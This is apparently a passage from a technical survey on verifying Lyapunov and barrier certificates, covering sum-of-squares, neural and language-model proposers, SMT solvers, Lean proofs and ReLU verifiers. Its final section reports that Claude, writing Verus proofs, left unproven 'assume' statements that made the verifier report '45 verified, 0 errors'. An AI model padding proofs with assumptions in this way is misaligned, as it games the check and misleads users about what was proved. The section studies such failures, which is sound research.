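The template method also works for differential equations, where one fixes the degree of a polynomial and solves for its coefficients. The obligations are harder than those for linear loops, because a polynomial must be positive at every state, and deciding whether a polynomial of degree four or more is ever negative is NP-hard. Control engineers therefore use a stronger condition that a solver can handle. Newer proposers drop the template and train a network or write a formula.

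### Sum-of-squares programming

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of polynomials is never negative. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² is never negative because it equals x² + (x − y)². One can look for such a form by writing the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is a vector of monomials and Q is a symmetric matrix. If some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v, the polynomial is a sum of squares. The converse also holds if z contains every monomial of degree up to half the polynomial's degree.

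Take the system ẋ = −x³ + y, ẏ = −x − y and the template V = ax² + by². Then

−V̇ = 2ax⁴ + 2(b − a)xy + 2by².

With z = (x, y, x²), the only matrix that fits is

```
    |   0     b − a    0  |
Q = | b − a    2b      0  |
    |   0      0      2a  |
```

The top left entry is 0 because −V̇ has no x² term. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has only zeros in that row, so a = b. This gives V = x² + y², up to scale, and V̇ = −2x⁴ − 2y², which is negative except at the origin.

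In general, the solver searches for the coefficients of V and the matrices together. Because V̇ is linear in the coefficients of V and the positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, the search, unlike network training, cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

The matrices grow quickly with the number of variables. If V̇ has degree 6, z needs 10 monomials for a system with two variables and 286 for one with ten. In tests by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, the sum-of-squares tool PRoTECT took 0.8 seconds to find a barrier for a linear system with four dimensions, 7.7 seconds for six and 67.8 seconds for eight. The dynamics must also be polynomial. If the controller is also unknown, its coefficients multiply those of V, and the problem is no longer convex. *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) notes that tools avoid this by restricting V, typically so that it does not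 depend on any variable that the control input acts on directly.

### Stable systems without a polynomial Lyapunov function

Some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstić and Pablo Parrilo gave the best-known example in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011):

ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y.

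Every trajectory converges to the origin. The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves it, since

V̇ = −(x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²) / (1 + x²).

The proof that no polynomial works, which Ahmadi also gives in the thesis *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), compares a candidate's values at two points. The trajectory that starts at (k, k) later passes through (eᵏ⁻¹, 1). For k = 10, x rises from 10 to about 8,103 while y falls from 10 to 1. A Lyapunov function has to be smaller at the second point. But a polynomial grows at most like a power of k at the first point and exponentially in k at the second, so for large k it is bigger there. (If the polynomial happens not to depend on x when y = 1, the same argument works at another value of y.)

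The difficulty here arises only far from the origin. The polynomial x² + y² decreases wherever y < 1, so it proves stability on the unit disc. More generally, according to *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013), polynomial Lyapunov functions exist on bounded regions when a polynomial system converges exponentially near its equilibrium. Without exponential convergence, they may not exist even locally. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives a stable system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function on any neighbourhood of the origin.

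Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured that homogeneous systems, in which every term has the same degree, are free of this problem. Jun Liu and Maxwell Fitzsimmons refuted the conjecture in July 2026, in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026), with the system

ẋ = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³, ẏ = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³.

Its trajectories spiral around the origin. Each full turn reduces the distance from the origin by a factor of about 535, although the distance grows during part of the turn. A Lyapunov function has to compensate for that growth, and (x² + y²)·exp(−10xy/(x² + y²)) does so.

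Ratios of polynomials would also have been enough. In *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018) proved that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has a Lyapunov function of that form, which semidefinite programming can find. So the limit comes partly from the kinds of function the search allows, as it did for loop invariants. A second limit is that a positive polynomial need not be a sum of squares. In *Converse Results on Existence of Sum of Squares Lyapunov Functions*, Ahmadi and Parrilo give a case where a polynomial Lyapunov function of the chosen degree exists but the sum-of-squares search does not find it.

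### The loss for a neural candidate

A network needs no template. The proposer trains it on sampled states, as νTerm does for ranking functions, with a loss that is positive wherever a condition fails. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, study systems that move in discrete steps from x to x′. Their loss at a sampled state is

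β·max(0, ρ·min(‖x‖, κ) − V(x)) + max(0, V(x′) − V(x) + δ).

The first term penalises a V that is not positive enough, and the second penalises a V that falls by less than δ. β, ρ, κ and δ are settings. Without the margin ρ, an almost flat function would have almost no loss. In continuous time, V̇(x) replaces V(x′) − V(x). For the Ahmadi–Krstić–Parrilo system and V = x² + y², the point (1, 2) has V̇ = −6 and adds nothing to the second term unless δ exceeds 6, while (3, 2) has V̇ = 10 and adds 10 + δ.

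A fixed δ > 0 is impossible to satisfy close to the equilibrium, where V hardly changes. Niloy and colleagues therefore require V to fall at a rate of at least k‖x‖², which shrinks to zero at the equilibrium.

The loss for a barrier function has one term for each of its three conditions. The third condition is hard to enforce in training because it applies only to states where B is zero. Random samples almost never lie exactly on that boundary, and the boundary moves whenever the weights change.

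### Conditions that hold by construction

Like νTerm's networks, some architectures satisfy part of the definition whatever their weights are. Subtracting g(0) from a network g gives V(0) = 0. Niloy and colleagues use

V(x) = (φ(x)·x)² + ε‖x‖²,

where φ is a network that outputs a vector (it also takes measured parameters such as the mass of a rocket). This V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. They build the controller in a similar way, so that it respects the limits on the control input and leaves the equilibrium where it is.

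Ledesma Martin and Pauli compare several such designs. The most successful was the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet, which has the form V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖². By construction, G stretches distances by a factor between μ and ν, so V lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖². These bounds rule out long, thin level sets and leave only the decrease condition to check.

### Training a controller with its certificate

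Abate describes two ways to include a controller. The first is to find a V such that every state has some control input that decreases V, then work out the inputs. The second is to train a specific controller together with V, so that the obligations apply to the system under that controller. Most of the neural methods described here take the second approach, which yields a ready-to-use controller.

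Training both networks from random weights often fails, because a random controller may make the system unstable and then no V exists. Ledesma Martin and Pauli train in three phases:

1. The controller learns to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for the linear approximation of the system near its equilibrium.
2. V is trained for that controller.
3. Both are trained together.

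During the last two phases, the proposer also looks for counterexamples by gradient ascent. It starts from random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that increases the violation fastest, keeping it inside the training region. This takes little compute and finds states that random sampling would miss, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. A verifier therefore checks the whole region at the end of each round, and the states it returns stay in the training data permanently.

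Niloy and colleagues use only gradient ascent, and stop when fewer than 1% of the states it finds violate the decrease condition. They tested the results only empirically, so the candidates for their pendulum and quadrotor controllers remain unproven.

### From Neural Lyapunov Control to set-based training

Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao introduced this kind of joint training in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), using the SMT solver dReal to find counterexamples. Their examples included path tracking for a wheeled vehicle. In 2021, Abate and others published FOSSIL, a general tool that uses the loop to produce Lyapunov and barrier functions. Most of its test systems had two or three dimensions, though one linear system had eight. FOSSIL 2.0 (2024) added support for controllers and discrete-time systems.

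Later methods report results on systems with more dimensions, but the dimension can overstate how hard a problem is. A ten-dimensional system from the tool LyZNet (2024) consists of five two-dimensional linear systems with weak quadratic links between them. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) collected 29 published test cases with five or more dimensions and kept only seven. Many of the others were variants of the same system or had extra variables that made the problem no harder.

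Kranzlmüller and colleagues replace alternating training and checking with a single procedure. Their loss applies to sets of states instead of single points. For the boundary condition, the program uses small sets to cover the states where B is zero, computes an upper bound on Ḃ that holds throughout each set, and penalises the bound unless it is safely below zero. When the total loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold everywhere and no separate verifier is necessary, but the code that computes these bounds becomes part of the trusted base.

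They ran the method ten times on each of 13 systems with two to nine dimensions, and it succeeded every time. FOSSIL also succeeded in every run on ten of the systems, and in 70% to 90% of runs on the other three. The largest gain was on an eight-dimensional linear system, where set-based training took 1.0 second on average and FOSSIL took 47.7. But FOSSIL was faster on four systems, including one with exponential terms, where it took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19. The required network size depended more on how complicated the dynamics were than on the number of dimensions.

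### Formulas from transformers

A network trained in this way works for only one system. In *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024), Alberto Alfarano, François Charton and Amaury Hayat instead trained transformers to take any system in symbolic form and output a Lyapunov function for it. Training requires many systems paired with Lyapunov functions, and finding a function for a given system is hard. They therefore mostly worked backwards, choosing a function V first and then constructing a system for which V decreases.

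As an example, we can construct the spiralling system from the first section by starting with V = x² + y², whose gradient is (2x, 2y). The velocity (−x, −y) points against the gradient and lowers V, while (y, −x) is at right angles to the gradient and leaves V unchanged. Their sum gives the system ẋ = −x + y, ẏ = −x − y. When V is more complicated, it is hard to guess from the expanded equations, so the system and its V make a useful exercise.

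Systems built backwards may differ from those that people want to solve. Alfarano and colleagues improved their results by adding to the training data a few examples that a sum-of-squares solver had solved. Their models found Lyapunov functions for polynomial systems more often than existing solvers did, and also found them for some non-polynomial systems.

General language models need no such training. In 2025, Ali Taheri and colleagues published BarrierBench, a set of 100 safety problems. They had a language model propose barriers, and controllers where needed, and gave it counterexamples from SMT solvers. This method solved 90 of the problems. However, many of the 100 are easy. When Cao and colleagues chose systems for their own benchmark, they dropped 54 of them because, for example, the controller could cancel the nonlinear terms or the extra variables had no effect on the others.

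### LLM2Cert

LLM2Cert, released in October 2026, adds a proof assistant to this loop:

1. The model, GPT-5.6-sol, proposes a formula for the certificate and, if necessary, one for the controller.
2. Trusted code derives the obligations and tests them at a few thousand sampled states. Any violation goes back to the model.
3. SMT solvers attempt the obligations they can express, with 30 seconds for each. A genuine counterexample also goes back to the model.
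4. For the obligations that remain, the same model writes proofs in Lean. It cannot change the statement to be proved. If a proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to six rounds in all.

The model is allowed five candidates and 40 minutes per system. With each formula, it must supply notes on why the certificate works, including the bounds a proof would use.

The main worked example has two control inputs, u and v, each between −1 and 1:

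ẋ = y + u, ẏ = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + v.

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). In the sign convention used here, the model proposed B = x² + y² − 1, with u = −x/(1 + x²) and v = −y/(1 + y²). (The parser rejected its first answer, which had the right formula but began with "B =".) B is at most −0.64 at the start and positive on the unsafe disc, and neither input ever exceeds ½ in size. On the circle where B = 0,

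Ḃ = xy(1.4 − 0.2x²) − 0.4(1 + cos x)y² − 2x²/(1 + x²) − 2y²/(1 + y²).

The first term is at most 0.7, because xy is at most ½ on the circle. The cosine term is never positive. The last two terms come from the controller and sum to at most −1, since x² and y² are at most 1. So Ḃ is at most −0.3. Without the controller, Ḃ would be about +0.3 at x = y = 0.71, so the circle is a barrier only because the model also produced a suitable controller.

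SMT solvers timed out on the condition with the cosine but confirmed the others. The model proved the cosine condition in Lean on its third attempt, after errors in the name and use of a lemma.

The benchmark has 105 systems: 80 from the literature, 11 extended versions of published systems, and 14 new ones with five to ten dimensions. It includes the Ahmadi–Krstić–Parrilo system twice, once on the unit disc and once on the whole plane.

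| Configuration | Literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The SMT-only and Lean-only versions could revise their candidates, but they solved fewer systems than the first proposals did when both verifiers were available, so having two kinds of verifier seems to matter at least as much as making further guesses. Cao and colleagues derived the figure of 63 from full runs that needed no feedback of any kind. The 18 additional successes therefore include cases where the model only had to repair a Lean proof, so they do not measure how often it found a better certificate.

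In six of the 24 failures, the model produced no readable candidate in time. In the other 18, candidates reached the Lean stage, and for most of these failures nobody knows whether the last candidate was valid. The success rate was 83% on safety problems and 54% on problems that required finding a set that trajectories never leave. It was lower on the new systems than on those from the literature, which could be because the new systems were harder or because the model was familiar with published examples.

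Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier tools on the 51 systems that at least one of those tools supports. LLM2Cert solved 40 of these systems. The earlier tools together solved 19 under their own conditions, some of which are looser than LLM2Cert's. They solved two systems that LLM2Cert could not. FOSSIL 2.0 solved 8 of the 49 systems it supports, far below its success rate in the tests of Kranzlmüller and colleagues. This may be because many of these systems have unbounded domains, which dReal cannot handle.

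### A network or a formula?

The barrier in the cosine example takes a few lines to check by hand, but Ledesma Martin and Pauli's certificate networks have over 300 parameters and their controllers another 177. To check the decrease condition, the verifier has to represent the certificate network twice, at the current state and the next, and go through the region cell by cell. A network with smooth activations such as tanh also introduces non-polynomial terms that a polynomial formula would avoid, even if the system is polynomial. A formula can also cover the whole plane, while a network learns from samples of a bounded region.

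In return, a network can take a shape that nobody thought to write down. Ledesma Martin and Pauli measured this by the area of the region from which their verifier could show convergence (apart from a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium that it skips). They compared networks with a plain quadratic formula, for which only the controller needed training. These are the averages over five runs for the formula and the best network design:

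| System | Region checked | PLNet | Quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Training region | 132 | 60 |
| Pendulum | Extended as far as the check succeeds | 821 | 324 |
| Path tracking | Training region | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Path tracking | Extended as far as the check succeeds | 24 | 56 |

The network did better than the quadratic on the pendulum. On path tracking, it did slightly better inside the region it had trained on, but the quadratic covered more than twice the area when the check extended beyond that region. Both systems have only two dimensions.

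Some methods combine the two. SynNLF (2025) trains a network whose output is a polynomial, so that sum-of-squares methods can check it. Other methods distil a trained network into a simpler one before verifying it.

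## Checking Lyapunov and barrier candidates over the real numbers

An obligation for a Lyapunov or barrier function covers infinitely many states packed together, so samples alone cannot prove it. Take the system ẋ = −x + x³ and the candidate V = x², for which

V̇ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x² + 2x⁴.

This is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and positive for |x| > 1, where trajectories run off to infinity. The claim that V̇ is negative everywhere between −1.001 and 1.001 except at 0 is false, but only about one state in a thousand violates it, so a test of 1,000 random states has a 37% chance of finding no violation. In higher dimensions, the share of violating states can be far smaller. LLM2Cert, the system of Cao and colleagues, therefore uses its few thousand samples only to reject candidates.

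### Exact arithmetic for polynomials

If the system and the certificate are both polynomial, algorithms can decide every obligation exactly. With one variable, it is enough to check the sign of V̇ at one point in each gap between neighbouring roots, because the sign cannot change within a gap. Here the roots are −1, 0 and 1. At x = ½, V̇ is −3/8, so V̇ is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, including at points arbitrarily close to the origin.

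With several variables, the algorithm eliminates one variable at a time and divides the space into pieces on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign. The number of pieces can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The SMT solvers Z3, cvc5 and Yices combine such algorithms with faster shortcuts. Their answers are exact unless they run out of time.

The method does not extend to sines, exponentials or networks with tanh units. Gao, Avigad and Clarke point out in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) that adding the sine function alone makes the general problem undecidable.

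### dReal and delta-sat

Gao and colleagues proposed a slightly weaker question that a program can always answer. The input is a formula whose variables all have finite bounds, together with a small number δ > 0. The solver returns one of two answers:

- **unsat**: the formula has no solution.
- **delta-sat**: the formula has a solution once δ has loosened every constraint. For example, x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ, and g ≥ 0 becomes g ≥ −δ.

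An unsat answer is a full proof, as it would be from an exact solver. A delta-sat answer may mean a real violation or only a point that comes close to one. If the original formula has no solution but the loosened one does, both answers count as correct, and the solver may give either.

The proof that this question is decidable uses a finite grid. On a bounded region, one can compute how fast the functions in the formula change, and so make the grid fine enough that each function's value at any state differs by less than δ/4 from its value at the nearest grid point. Approximate values at the grid points are then enough to answer the question. For formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions, the problem is NP-complete.

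dReal, the solver built on this theory, searches boxes of states instead of a fixed grid. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, describe the search:

1. Compute an interval that is sure to contain every value of the expression on the box.
2. If the interval shows that the condition holds throughout the box, discard the box.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in two and repeat on both halves.
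4. If a box becomes narrower than the tolerance and is still undecided, return it as a possible violation.

Consider V̇ = −2x² + 2x⁴ for x between 0.1 and 0.9. The first term lies between −1.62 and −0.02 and the second between 0.0002 and 1.3122, so the sum lies between −1.62 and 1.30. This is inconclusive because the upper bound is positive, which happens only because it combines x = 0.1 in the first term with x = 0.9 in the second. Repeated halving gives six smaller intervals, and the upper bound is negative on each. If V̇ is instead written as −2x²(1 − x²), the first factor is at most −0.02 and the second at least 0.19, so V̇ is at most −0.0038 and no halving is needed. The running time can therefore depend on how the proposer writes its formula.

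A box that dReal returns may not contain a true violation, so Hu and colleagues sample states around it and add to the training data only those that fail their conditions. For the case where dReal finds no violation, *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes it as producing logical proofs that an interactive theorem prover could check, so the search itself would not need to be trusted.

### The problem at the origin

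A Lyapunov function and its derivative are both zero at the equilibrium, so close to it they satisfy their conditions by less than any fixed tolerance. To check the decrease condition for V = x², the solver looks for a nonzero x with −2x² + 2x⁴ ≥ 0. With δ = 0.001, the constraint loosens to −2x² + 2x⁴ ≥ −0.001, which holds for |x| up to about 0.022. The loosened constraint for the positivity check, x² ≤ 0.001, holds over a slightly wider range, up to about 0.032. The solver can therefore return delta-sat for a valid certificate.

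A smaller δ doesn't solve this, since dividing δ by 100 only shrinks the uncertain interval tenfold. Exact arithmetic doesn't either, because the upper bound on V̇ is at least 0 on any interval that contains 0. The search could cover the intervals from 0.01 to 0.02, from 0.005 to 0.01 and so on, but it would need infinitely many to reach the origin.

The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the check and prove a weaker result. For a different system, ẋ = 0.0001x − x³, again with V = x², the derivative V̇ = 2x²(0.0001 − x²) is negative whenever |x| > 0.01. A check that excludes |x| < 0.02 therefore passes, even though the origin is unstable and trajectories settle at 0.01 or −0.01. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2025) concludes from such a check that every trajectory eventually enters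 the ball and remains there. But if the ball is not a sublevel set of V, a trajectory can leave it again. It will still stay inside the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball, provided the conditions hold on the rest of that set.

For many engineering purposes, convergence to within a millimetre of the target is good enough. To prove true convergence, Hu and colleagues add a separate argument inside the ball:

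1. Compute the linear approximation of the system at the equilibrium and check that it is stable.
2. Find a quadratic function that decreases along the linear system.
3. Use a bound on the second derivatives of the dynamics to find a neighbourhood in which the nonlinear terms are too small to spoil the decrease.
4. Check that the excluded ball fits inside a sublevel set of the quadratic function that lies within this neighbourhood.

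For ẋ = −x + x³, the linear approximation is ẋ = −x, along which V = x² decreases at the rate 2x². Suppose the excluded ball has radius 0.04. The second derivative of −x + x³ is 6x, which has absolute value at most 0.24 in the ball. The nonlinear part is therefore at most 0.12x² in absolute value and changes V̇ by at most 0.24|x|³, which is less than 0.01x² away from the origin. So V̇ is below −1.99x² everywhere in the ball except the origin. Together with a solver's check outside the ball, this completes the proof. The argument does not work for a system like ẋ = −x³, which is stable but has a linear part of zero. Hu and colleagues estimate the second-derivative bound from densely sampled states, so their local step is not strictly a proof. Interval arithmetic could supply a rigorous bound.

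The third option is to prove the original condition exactly. Here the factored form −2x²(1 − x²) gives a one-line proof. Cao and colleagues require exact conditions throughout their benchmark and restore the balls that earlier papers left out. When they rechecked nine certificates from two earlier SMT-based tools, the result for four was delta-sat, which leaves the validity of those four open.

### ReLU networks as mixed-integer programs

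When the certificate is a neural network, the choice of activation function determines which methods apply. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so the whole network is made of linear pieces. A mixed-integer solver can represent it exactly. Suppose a lies between −2 and 3. With an extra unknown b that must be 0 or 1, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ 3b, y ≤ a + 2(1 − b).

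These constraints force y = a when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. The solver then maximises the violation of an obligation over all states and all choices of the b's. If the maximum is below zero, the obligation is proved. Otherwise, the maximising state is the worst counterexample.

The dynamics must also be piecewise linear, or the user must replace them with a piecewise linear approximation and account for the error. Each unit that could be on or off adds a binary variable, so n such units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that both mixed-integer and SMT checks scale poorly with network size.

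A ReLU network also has no derivative at the creases where two linear pieces meet, which leaves a mathematical gap. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that some earlier checks assumed that the derivative of a ReLU unit is a step function, without proving that this is enough for safety.

### Bound propagation with branch-and-bound

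Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It takes a network and a box of inputs, and bounds each unit's output between two straight lines. If a lies between −1 and 3, then max(0, a) lies below ¾(a + 1) and above s·a for any slope s from 0 to 1. It combines these lines layer by layer into linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output over the whole box. The extreme values of these linear bounds are easy to compute.

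If the bounds do not settle the obligation, the program branches by dividing the box or by treating a unit separately as on and as off, and it computes tighter bounds for each case. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier of this kind, runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. The α stands for the adjustable slopes and the β for weights that account for the splits. The output is a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

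For a Lyapunov or barrier function in continuous time, the verifier must also bound the network's gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, and a product of two varying quantities p and q is not linear. Vertovec and colleagues use a standard trick. If p₀ and q₀ are lower bounds on p and q, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, so

pq ≥ p₀q + pq₀ − p₀q₀,

and the right-hand side is linear. They bound the dynamics in a similar way and refine the division of the state space wherever the result is inconclusive. The method works for smooth activations as well as ReLU, and handles larger networks than SMT-based checks. In the tests of Cao and colleagues it produced certificates for four of the eight systems it supports, and all four passed the strict recheck.

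Replacing a curve with a line always loses some precision. The losses multiply when the network and the dynamics are both nonlinear, which leads to many more splits.

### Hyperlyve: one linear region at a time

Hyperlyve, published in November 2026, removes one of the two sources of nonlinearity. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, start from the fact that a ReLU network divides the state space into regions with flat sides and is linear, up to a constant, on each. The input is a ReLU network, smooth dynamics and a bounded region such as a box. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

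1. Start in one region and cross each of its sides to find the neighbours, until no new regions appear. For deeper layers, subdivide each region in the same way, with many processors working in parallel.
2. Check positivity at the corners of each region, which is enough because a linear function has its minimum at a corner.
3. Check the decrease condition. The gradient of V is constant on a region, so only the dynamics need bounding. If the bounds are too loose, cut the region's bounding box in two and repeat.

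The simplest network for the running example is V = |x|, the sum of max(0, x) and max(0, −x). It has two regions, with gradients 1 and −1. For x > 0, V̇ = −x + x³, which is negative up to x = 1. Near the origin, V̇ shrinks in proportion to |x| instead of x², so a tolerance of 0.001 leaves only |x| ≤ 0.001 or so uncertain, compared with 0.022 for V = x². Hyperlyve still has to exclude a hole around the origin, with a radius of 10⁻⁶. Yarbrough and colleagues give a radius of about 10⁻² for the older tool LyZNet.

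They also prove that both checks are co-NP-complete. A violating state is a short proof that a candidate is invalid, but probably no method can always confirm a valid candidate in polynomial time. Positivity is easy to check given a list of all the corners, so it is hard only because there can be so many regions. The decrease condition can be hard to check even in a single region, because deciding whether a quadratic function ever reaches zero on a region with flat sides is NP-complete.

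The practical results are much better than the worst case. These are the times in seconds to verify valid Lyapunov networks, with a limit of one hour. VibeCheck is another recent verifier:

| System | Dimensions | α,β-CROWN | VibeCheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi–Krstić–Parrilo | 2 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | 143.2 |
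| Epidemic on a network | 5 | 139.7 | timeout | 3.2 |
| Epidemic on a network | 7 to 10 | timeout | timeout | 3.2 to 3.3 |

The comparison favors Hyperlyve because its own training loop produced the networks. The networks for the epidemic models have only 24 units and at most a few hundred regions, so the number of dimensions is a poor guide to the difficulty. Hyperlyve's result in a separate test is more impressive, since it enumerated 6.4 million regions of an eight-dimensional network in under 16 minutes.

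Hyperlyve also returns a counterexample from every region that fails. It found 221 counterexamples to an early candidate for the Lorenz system in 12 seconds. For a nearly valid robot-arm candidate, it found the first violation in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes. Training and checking together took Hyperlyve 53 minutes for the robot arm. The older tool FOSSIL was faster on the smallest epidemic models.

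Ren and colleagues use region enumeration for barrier functions. They visit only the regions that the barrier's zero level passes through, and require that the motion there not point towards the unsafe side. A non-strict inequality is enough, unlike in the B = x³ example from the first section, because the gradient of a linear piece cannot vanish on the boundary. Under mild assumptions about the set on the safe side, their condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so a violation proves that some trajectory leaves the set.

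### From a box to a region of attraction

Yarbrough and colleagues are wrong to infer from a successful check that the system is stable throughout the box, because a trajectory that starts in the box can leave it. One of their examples is the Ahmadi–Krstić–Parrilo system from the previous section, with ẋ = −x + xy, on the box where x and y lie between −10 and 10. At the corner (10, 10), ẋ is 90, so the trajectory leaves the box at once. It eventually converges, but the certificate cannot show this because the check covered only the box. The check would give the same result for a system that matches this one inside the box but sends the trajectory to infinity outside it.

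A region of attraction is a set from which every trajectory converges to the equilibrium. As in the first section, the starting points must lie in a sublevel set {V ≤ c}, and Cao and colleagues require this set to be bounded and to fit inside the checked region. To get such a set, one can choose any c below the minimum of V on the boundary of the box and keep the part of {V ≤ c} that contains the origin. For a ReLU network, this minimum lies at a corner of one of the network's linear regions. Hyperlyve already computes these corners, so finding the minimum should take little extra computation.

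The distinction also affects comparisons between tools. Yarbrough and colleagues note that Hyperlyve usually certifies a larger volume than LyZNet, but LyZNet certifies a region of attraction, while Hyperlyve certifies a box. A similar limit applies to barriers. In the benchmark of Cao and colleagues, a safety proof establishes that no trajectory reaches the unsafe set before leaving the domain, but it does not cover trajectories that leave and come back.

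### Grids for systems with random disturbances

Suppose the next state of a system is 0.5x + w, where w is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. No function can be certain to decrease at every step, so the certificate only has to decrease on average. For V = x², the expected value at the next step is 0.25x² + 0.01, so the expected change is

0.01 − 0.75x².

This is positive near the origin, where the disturbance pushes the state away. The obligation therefore applies only outside a target set, say |x| < 0.2, and the claim is that the system reaches that set.

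A grid can prove this using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. For |x| ≤ 1, the slope of the expected change in V is at most 1.5 in size. The grid points are 0.2, 0.22, 0.24, …, 1 and their negatives. Every state outside the target is within 0.01 of a grid point, so its expected change differs from the value there by at most 0.015. The value at each grid point is −0.02 or lower, so V falls by at least 0.005 on average from every such state. Since V starts at 1 or less and is never negative, the system reaches the target within 200 steps on average.

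In this case samples do amount to a proof, because the Lipschitz constant limits how much the values can change between them. But the number of points grows quickly with dimension. This grid has 41 on each side, and 41 points along each of ten dimensions would make more than 10¹⁶. A neural certificate adds two complications. First, the expected value is usually an integral with no simple formula, so the verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells and uses the largest value of V in each. Second, the easiest way to get a Lipschitz constant for a network is to multiply bounds for its layers, but the result is often far above the true constant. A constant ten times too large requires a grid ten times finer in every dimension. Bound propagation can replace the single constant with separate bounds for each cell, and Vertovec and colleagues mention earlier work that used it for barrier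 functions of random systems in discrete time.

### Which obligations need a proof assistant?

LLM2Cert gives some evidence of how far SMT solvers get when the certificates are formulas and the conditions are exact. The 81 certificates it verified came with 296 obligations. SMT solvers discharged 253 of them (85%) and the other 43 went to Lean:

- 13 after the solvers timed out
- 8 after dReal, with δ = 0.001, answered delta-sat
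- 19 because the system chose Lean without trying a solver
- 3 because they had no SMT encoding (they state that V grows without limit in every direction, which proofs of stability on the whole space require)

Not all 43 required Lean. In a separate run on every obligation the solvers could express, they discharged 270 within 30 seconds each, leaving 26. Of these, 20 concerned how the certificate changes along the dynamics. The solvers discharged all the obligations about the value at the equilibrium, positivity and limits on the control input.

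Cao and colleagues also gave all 81 certificates to each kind of verifier alone, with up to 15 minutes per obligation:

| Verifier | Polynomial systems (41) | Non-polynomial systems (40) |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 18 |
| Lean only | 30 | 34 |
| Both, as in LLM2Cert | 41 | 40 |

For polynomial systems, Lean verified nothing that exact solvers could not, and it was about 300 times slower, taking 512 seconds per verified system on average against their 1.65. For non-polynomial systems, the solvers failed on more than half. Raising their time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per obligation increased the number of certificates they verified only from 58 to 59 of the 81. Lean can verify many of the certificates the solvers missed because a proof can directly use facts such as "1 + cos x is never negative", on an unbounded domain and right up to the origin.

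Most of Lean's time goes into finding a proof. The model repairs many more failed proofs when it gets detailed feedback. Of 26 obligations whose first proof failed, it repaired one when told only that the attempt had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when the system also classified the error and looked up relevant lemmas.

The last row of the table has perfect scores because it covers only the 81 certificates that LLM2Cert had verified. These are also short formulas that a language model wrote while working towards a proof. The figures don't show whether Lean could do as well on a certificate network with hundreds of weights, where no comparable insight is available to shorten the proof.

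## How invalid certificates have been accepted

The acceptance theorem rules out false results only if its five premises hold. The claim must stay fixed, trusted code must derive the obligations, the verifier must be sound, the procedure must accept only when every obligation has been proved, and the obligations must imply the claim. Each premise has failed, either in a published system or in an example small enough to check by hand. In many of these cases the verifier answered its query correctly, but the query did not match what the user wanted to know.

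### Assumptions that nobody proved

Verification languages such as Dafny and Verus have an `assume` statement, which adds a fact without proof. People use it in unfinished proofs to see whether the rest would work. If an `assume` is left in, the verifier has proved only that the program is correct provided the assumed facts are true. In the faulty version of the running example, where x starts at 0 and reaches 700, adding the line `assume x != 700` just before the assertion makes the verifier report no errors.

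Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, counted these statements while Claude wrote Verus proofs for a doubly linked list, in which every item records both its neighbours. The count peaked at 75. After long sessions in which the user had to point out what the model had omitted, 11 assumptions remained, and the result was "45 verified, 0 errors". All 11 concerned a central step, the link between the chain of items in memory and the abstract sequence in the specification.

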